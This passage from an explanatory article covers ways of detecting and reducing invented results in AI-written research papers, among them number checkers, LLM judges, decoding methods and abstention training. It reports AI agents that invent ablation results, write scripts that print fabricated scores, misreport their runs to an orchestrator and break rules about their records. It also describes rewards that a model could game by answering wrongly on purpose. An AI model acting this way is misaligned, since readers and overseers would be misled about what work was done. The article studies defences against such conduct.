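### How often the checker is wrong

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval: 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the rules before labelling any numbers, so they could not have adjusted the rules to fit the labels.

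They also tested a language model as a verifier. Claude Opus 5.5 received the passage from the paper, the three best matches from the files and the annotators' instructions. The table compares the methods on all 211 results:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 158 of 158 (100%) | 50 of 53 (94%) |
| Value and context score, without decoys | 95 of 158 (60%) | 8 of 53 (15%) |
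| Full checker | 78 of 158 (49%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 (36%) |

The checker's 49% overstates its performance because certified numbers were overrepresented in the sample. After weighting, it found about a third of the traceable numbers. The language model found nearly all of them, but it accepted almost three times as many unsupported numbers as the checker did. All 19 of the language model's mistakes involved values from the wrong source, and it correctly rejected the six numbers that were not in the files.

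The decoys help more with invented values than the table shows. When the researchers deliberately shifted 1,351 numbers, the checker certified 18.9% of them without decoys and 1.3% with decoys. In the table, the decoys removed 17 traceable numbers to avoid one error, but the labelled sample contained few numbers that were absent from the files, so it could not show this benefit.

A researcher can combine the two methods by accepting only the numbers that both the checker and the language model accept. On 129 results that were not used to tune any method, both accepted 52 numbers, and 51 of these were traceable. A person needs to check the remaining numbers.

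### Numbers that remain unverified

The checker did not certify 126 of the 211 results, but 80 of those were traceable, so treating every uncertified number as false would have been wrong in most cases. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, it had found the right entry, but the score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In six, neighbouring values in a dense table matched equally well. In the other 18, an unrelated entry scored higher.

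Some correct numbers are not in any file because the agent calculated them while writing. For example, a paper may report accuracies of 84.2% and 81.7%, and give the difference of 2.5 points as the effect of a component. The files may contain both accuracies but not the difference, so the checker could verify the accuracies and leave the effect unverified. Someone would have to subtract one accuracy from the other and confirm that both runs used the same data.

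Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. This may be because only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper were about tracing numbers, so it mostly checked the headline results.

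The researchers attribute the gap between agents to how traceable their numbers are. They argue that the checker is equally good at finding traceable numbers for all agents, because in the labelled sample it found 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the rest. But they had drawn about 40% of each paper's sample from certified numbers, which would make these percentages similar even if the checker worked better for some agents. If the checker found only half of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers, it could not have correctly certified 63% of all that agent's numbers. Part of the gap may therefore come from clearer file labels or simpler sentences. The GPT-6 Astra figure also rests on only four papers.

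### A second judge

Language models can also check a whole paper against its records, as GPT-6 Astra did for *Into the Unknown*. The model graded every paper four times and gave the same verdict all four times on 90% of the individual criteria. As with semantic entropy, this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers using the same instructions and criteria as the first judge. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while the first judge had passed six. They agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude alone passed seven and the first judge alone passed one.

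Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the openly available models last. The choice of judge strongly affects how many papers pass, but it may affect the ranking less. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient with agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The second judge also ran in different software with different access to the files, so the models may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Nobody has checked by hand which judge was right on the 438 criteria where they differed.

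### Traceable numbers from bad experiments

A certified number matches a saved result, but the experiment that produced the result may be worthless. The AI Scientist planned to vary the number of folds, but its code used two every time. The scores from those runs were real, so a checker could trace them to the right file and certify them. The false gains from code that used the statistics of a test batch would also pass.

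So would the output of a script that prints invented scores after a failed run, because the checker doesn't read code.

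## Methods that reduce invented results, and how well they work

A checker can flag an invented accuracy figure only after a model has written it. Developers have also tried to stop models from inventing such figures. Some change the decoding rule or the training, while others give the model better documents or have ordinary code write the numbers.

### Changing how the model picks its words

Factual-nucleus sampling, from 2022, assumes that random choices do more harm late in a sentence, where fewer continuations are true. It is top-p sampling with a threshold that shrinks at each token and resets at the next sentence. For token $t$ of a sentence, the threshold is

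$$\rho_t=\max(\omega,\ \rho\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

With a starting value $\rho$ of 0.9, a decay $\lambda$ of 0.9 and a floor $\omega$ of 0.3, the threshold at the tenth token is 0.35. In the earlier example, the invented numbers had probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.28, and "was not run" had 0.02. If the number is the tenth token in its sentence, the only remaining choice is the invented 81.7%.

DoLa, from 2023, compares the probabilities at the network's last layer with those that an earlier layer would give. It assumes that later layers add factual knowledge, so it favours tokens whose probability has grown:

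$$\text{score}_i=\log q_i^{\text{last}}-\log q_i^{\text{early}}$$

To keep out nonsense, DoLa first discards every token with a final probability below a tenth of the top token's. In the example this limit is 0.04, so it discards "was not run" before the comparison.

A newer method deals with models that have the right document in the prompt but write something they learned in training instead. Chen, Wang and Hu (2026), in *SFAD*, build on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them to save time. They trained the small model on about 36,000 examples to prefer answers that agree with the document. When the two models disagree strongly and the small one is confident, the method adjusts the larger model's scores:

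$$z_i^*=z_i^{\text{large}}+g\,\max(0,\ z_i^{\text{small}}-z_i^{\text{large}})$$

The factor $g$ is close to 1 when the disagreement is strong, and the adjustment applies only to tokens that the small model finds plausible. Suppose a log records 82.9%. The large model gives "82.9%" a score of 1 and "81.7%" a score of 2, while the small model gives them 3 and 0. With $g=1$, "82.9%" rises to 3 and "81.7%" stays at 2. If these are the only candidates, the probability of the correct number goes from 27% to 73%. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

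In tests with Qwen3-14B as the large model, the share of exact answers rose from 41.8% to 52.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and from 53.9% to 85.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA. The advertised 2.48-fold speedup comes from a separate test on 200 examples. The running times in the main tests imply only a 1.2- to 1.3-fold speedup.

If the log has no ablation, there is no correct number for the small model to favour. The false answers in the new training data contain a swapped name, a changed number or a reversed relation, so they train the model to choose the document's number over another one, but not to detect that the document has none. No decoding rule can supply the result of a run that never happened, because it can only choose among continuations, and none of them contains that result. Training can make the best available continuation, "was not run", more likely.

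### Rewarding "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is close to the change that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed for grading. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

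A reward for correctness alone gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so a group with one of each doesn't teach the model when to abstain. The new reward gives "I don't know" a higher score than the wrong answer.

These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
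|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Correctness only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No | Abstention allowed | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Correctness only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Abstention allowed | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When given documents, the model that could abstain had a wrong-answer rate 28.9 points lower than the model trained only for correctness, and a correct-answer rate 7.8 points lower. It therefore lost about one correct answer for every four errors it avoided. That is a good trade for a research paper, where an invented result does more harm than a gap, but may not be for a quiz.

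The loss of correct answers can be larger. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same fixed reward to the same Llama model and tested it on biomedical questions. Wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 4.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 55.8% to 39.0%. The paper's own method rewards abstention only if every answer in the group is wrong, and otherwise penalises it as heavily as an error. With this method, the model answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 9.5% wrongly. With training for correctness alone, it answered 66.0% correctly, so even the paper's method gave up answers that the model could have learned to give.

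The rule can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model guesses an answer correctly 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight guesses will include at least one correct answer, and training on those groups discourages abstention. A question about the result of an ablation that nobody ran has no correct answer, so abstaining would always earn the reward. But the training questions all had answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also learn to abstain on questions that have none.

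The right reward for abstaining depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 cut the share of medical exam questions that Qwen-3-4B answered incorrectly from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model abstained on 41.0%, which leaves 48.7% correct. The same reward made the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstain on every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models hardly ever wrote "I don't know" during training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward.

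*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave abstentions the same reward as correct answers. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original value. A model that always abstained would earn the full reward, so the method relies on training that changes the model's behaviour as little as possible.

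### Training that silences a model

A heavier penalty for errors should make a model more selective. With a penalty of 9, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel this effect.

Suppose a model abstains in four of five attempts and answers wrongly in the fifth. With a penalty of 9, the mean reward is −1.8 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the wrong answer's advantage is $(-9+1.8)/3.6=-2$. With a penalty of 1, the mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantage is again −2. A single correct answer among four abstentions has an advantage of +2. When answers are this rare, training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, regardless of the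 penalty.

Penalties can also make a model stop answering altogether. Let $s$ be the probability that it answers. Training changes the score that determines $s$ at a rate proportional to $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when $s$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $s$ is 0.001. Developers usually add a pull back towards the model's original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull is also multiplied by $s(1-s)$, so neither it nor the reward has much effect once the model almost never answers.

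Difficult questions can cause this collapse on easy ones because many of the same weights determine whether the model answers either kind. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and difficult questions in which answering everything would lose points, and tested it on 500 new easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the difficult questions' effect on the reward, the median stayed at 1.000. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed, and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

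The experiment doesn't show that abstention training usually fails, because the researchers chose a mixture that met their conditions for collapse and the model could choose only between two first tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a fixed reward also led models to abstain on every question, so developers need to track how often a model answers as well as how often it is wrong.

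### Reporting confidence

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer then withholds answers below a chosen confidence when people use the model. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the reported confidence, the reward is

$$R=\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

A model that is right with probability $q$ maximises the average of the last two terms by reporting $c=q$. With those terms alone, a model with $q=0.3$ would average 0.79 by reporting $c=0.3$, but it could get 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. The term $\alpha Y$ rewards correct answers to prevent this.

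With $\alpha=1$, a model that reports zero confidence gets a reward of 1 whether it is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to improve. The reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the same apart from a constant, so it has the same weakness. Che and colleagues used $\alpha=2$.

The small model's confidence passed the threshold on 47% of the easier questions before this training and on about 80% after it. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, confidence passed the threshold on 98% of questions after training, and accuracy was 94%. The confidence came from a probe on the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would state the right confidence in words. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained stated confidence instead, and found that the model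 became less confident in its wrong answers but reasoned no less accurately.

A model's reported confidence reduces invented results only if somebody acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated and still make many avoidable errors. If a model invents the result "accuracy fell to 81.7%" and reports 5% confidence in it, that confidence may be reasonable, but the invented result is still in the draft.

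Recent models do better on tests that penalise wrong answers, but they still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* asks 6,000 questions and gives a score from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as correct ones. The best score in the original paper was 4.8, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 24% wrongly, which means it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on nearly three quarters of the questions it did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest such rate, at 1%. A model can achieve that by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, so the rate alone doesn't show how useful the model is.

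### Changing a question and changing it back

Training a model on counterfactual questions normally requires correct answers to them, which are expensive to write. Lin and colleagues avoid this with double counterfactual consistency. The model works through three steps:

1. It answers the original question. A shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. It sold 25 OLED sets.
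2. It invents a change and answers the new question. If a promotion sells five more smart TVs and the total stays at 40, the shop sold 20 OLED sets.
3. It undoes the change and answers again. The answer should be 25.

The first and third answers should match, so the check can expose a mistake in handling the change without a known correct answer to the second question. In another problem, Qwen3 8B worked out that a woman needed four bottles of sunscreen, then supposed that she applied it half as often. When it tried to undo the change, it also doubled the size of the bottles and got two instead of four.

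A developer can use the check to select answers, by sampling until the first and third agree. This took 3.97 attempts on average. Selection improves accuracy only if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Suppose 40% of attempts are right, and that right attempts pass half the time and wrong ones a fifth of the time. The share of passing attempts that are right is then

$$\frac{0.4\times0.5}{0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.2}=62.5\%$$

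If wrong attempts passed just as often, the share would stay at 40%. A developer can also use agreement as a reward in training.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on six open models, using it for both training and selection. On school mathematics problems with an extra condition or an irrelevant detail, both uses mostly gave more correct answers than asking directly, and training did slightly better than selection. But Qwen models did worse on the problems with irrelevant details, because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual reasoning. Selection helped these models once the researchers removed the examples. On altered Python programs, Llama models improved but the others got worse. On the original mathematics problems, the method did little or no better than worked examples alone.

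A consistent answer can still be wrong. In one problem, Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise the answer is 0. He is only five years older, so the correct answer is 0, but a Llama model gave 55 as both its first and third answers. The researchers had deliberately trained this model for too long, and it had learned to repeat its first answer, which was still in its text when it wrote the third. Generating each step separately removes this shortcut but takes more computing. Even then, a model could ignore the change to the problem and answer "25" all three times, because the check doesn't cover the middle answer.

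An invented ablation can pass a consistency check in the same way. A model might write that accuracy fell to 81.7%, give 83.0% for a training set twice as large, then undo the change and return to 81.7%. The first and last answers agree even though nobody trained a classifier on either training set.

### Retrieval and its remaining errors

Retrieval addresses missing knowledge by searching for documents and adding them to the prompt. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it raised correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7% for Llama without extra training. Wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model abstained less often. For Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. Retrieval therefore doesn't reliably stop a model from guessing, and Llama with retrieval had its lowest error rate when it was also trained to abstain.

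Retrieval works better against invented references. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from search tools that retrieve papers. He concluded from this test and earlier studies that such tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and use code to verify each citation. His sample was small. Even if none of the 100 references were fake, the true rate of invented references could plausibly be as high as 3%.

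Tay found that two kinds of error remain: mistakes copied from the source index, and citations of real papers that don't support the claim. For example, a tool could cite the dulaglutide trial as evidence about adults, although its patients were young people. Retrieval also can't find an ablation that nobody ran. It may return similar ablations from other papers, which make it easier for the model to invent a plausible number.

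### Keeping results out of the model's hands

Research agents could also use code to fill in exact details. Instead of writing "81.7%", the model would write a placeholder that names a result file, and a program would insert the value. If the file didn't exist, the program would not produce the paper. This would prevent copying errors and numbers with no recorded source, but a model could still name the wrong file or write a script that saves made-up scores.

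The Jr. AI Scientist tested only part of the idea of inserting numbers automatically. Its ready-made tables reduced copying errors but did not prevent invented ablations. Full insertion would also cover the numbers in the prose, but the agent could still write "accuracy fell sharply" without giving a number. Full insertion remains a proposal, and its benefits have not been measured here.

Registering comparisons in advance would address a different fault, unreported runs. Before the first run, the system would save a list of planned experiments and the number of attempts allowed, in a place the agent can't edit. A program would later compare the finished runs with that list. This would have exposed the runs missing from the "41/41" report, and it would tell readers how many attempts the agent made. Software would have to enforce the plan, because the agents in *Into the Unknown* often broke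 written rules about matching their records. That study did not test a locked plan.

Independent checking has more direct support from the orchestrator that caught its subagents' misreports and the number checker combined with a language model, though the samples were small in both cases. Any such checker needs its own access to the plan, code and records as well as the paper.

### What a machine can prove

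In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the whole argument. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. The software then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and it rejects a made-up step however convincing it sounds.

The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show the limits of machine-checked proofs as a safeguard. Only some of the manuscripts have them, and mathematicians still have to find any gaps in the others. Even when a proof has been checked, someone has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim. For example, if the formal theorem assumes that a number is positive but the manuscript claims the result for all numbers, the claim can be false even though the proof is valid.

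A proof checker such as Lean can't establish that an empirical counterfactual is true, because that depends on facts outside the argument. In the earlier drug trial, Lean could verify that a treated survivor's 57% chance of surviving without the drug follows from the monotonicity assumption, but not that the assumption is true. For an ablation, it could verify that 84.2 minus 81.7 is 2.5, but checking the 81.7 requires training the classifier.

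### Bans and reference checks

Research institutions mostly act on errors that are easy to prove. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output. The Next Web reports that authors may still use language models for drafting, editing or analysis. The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026), such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, authors must get new papers accepted elsewhere before posting them on arXiv, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

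The high threshold keeps authors from being penalized over a mistaken warning, but it also lets most invented results go unpenalized. An instruction to insert the real accuracy, left in the paper, is clear evidence of carelessness. If the author replaces it with an invented "81.7%", the paper becomes more misleading and the evidence disappears. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

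Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals run automated reference checks before peer review and search papers they have already published. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, they also want article records to include information about integrity checks, and research misconduct databases to have a separate category for fabricated references. These are proposals, but the organisers of ICLR 2026 have already rejected papers for fabricated references. A journal that also rejects papers for this reason will need people to confirm each automated warning.

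None of the audits described earlier can show whether the arXiv ban works. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data end in August 2025, nine months before the announcement. A simple comparison of arXiv before and after the ban would also mislead, because the use of language models keeps changing. A better estimate would subtract the change at a repository without such a ban:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{arXiv}_{\text{after}}-\text{arXiv}_{\text{before}})-(\text{other}_{\text{after}}-\text{other}_{\text{before}})$$

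In August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv were hallucinated. Suppose that a later audit finds 0.45% and 0.35%, and that bioRxiv has no ban like arXiv's. The rate on arXiv would have risen by 0.08 percentage points less than the rate on bioRxiv, which would suggest that the ban helped, assuming the two rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount. The comparison would overstate the benefit if careless authors had moved their papers from arXiv to bioRxiv.
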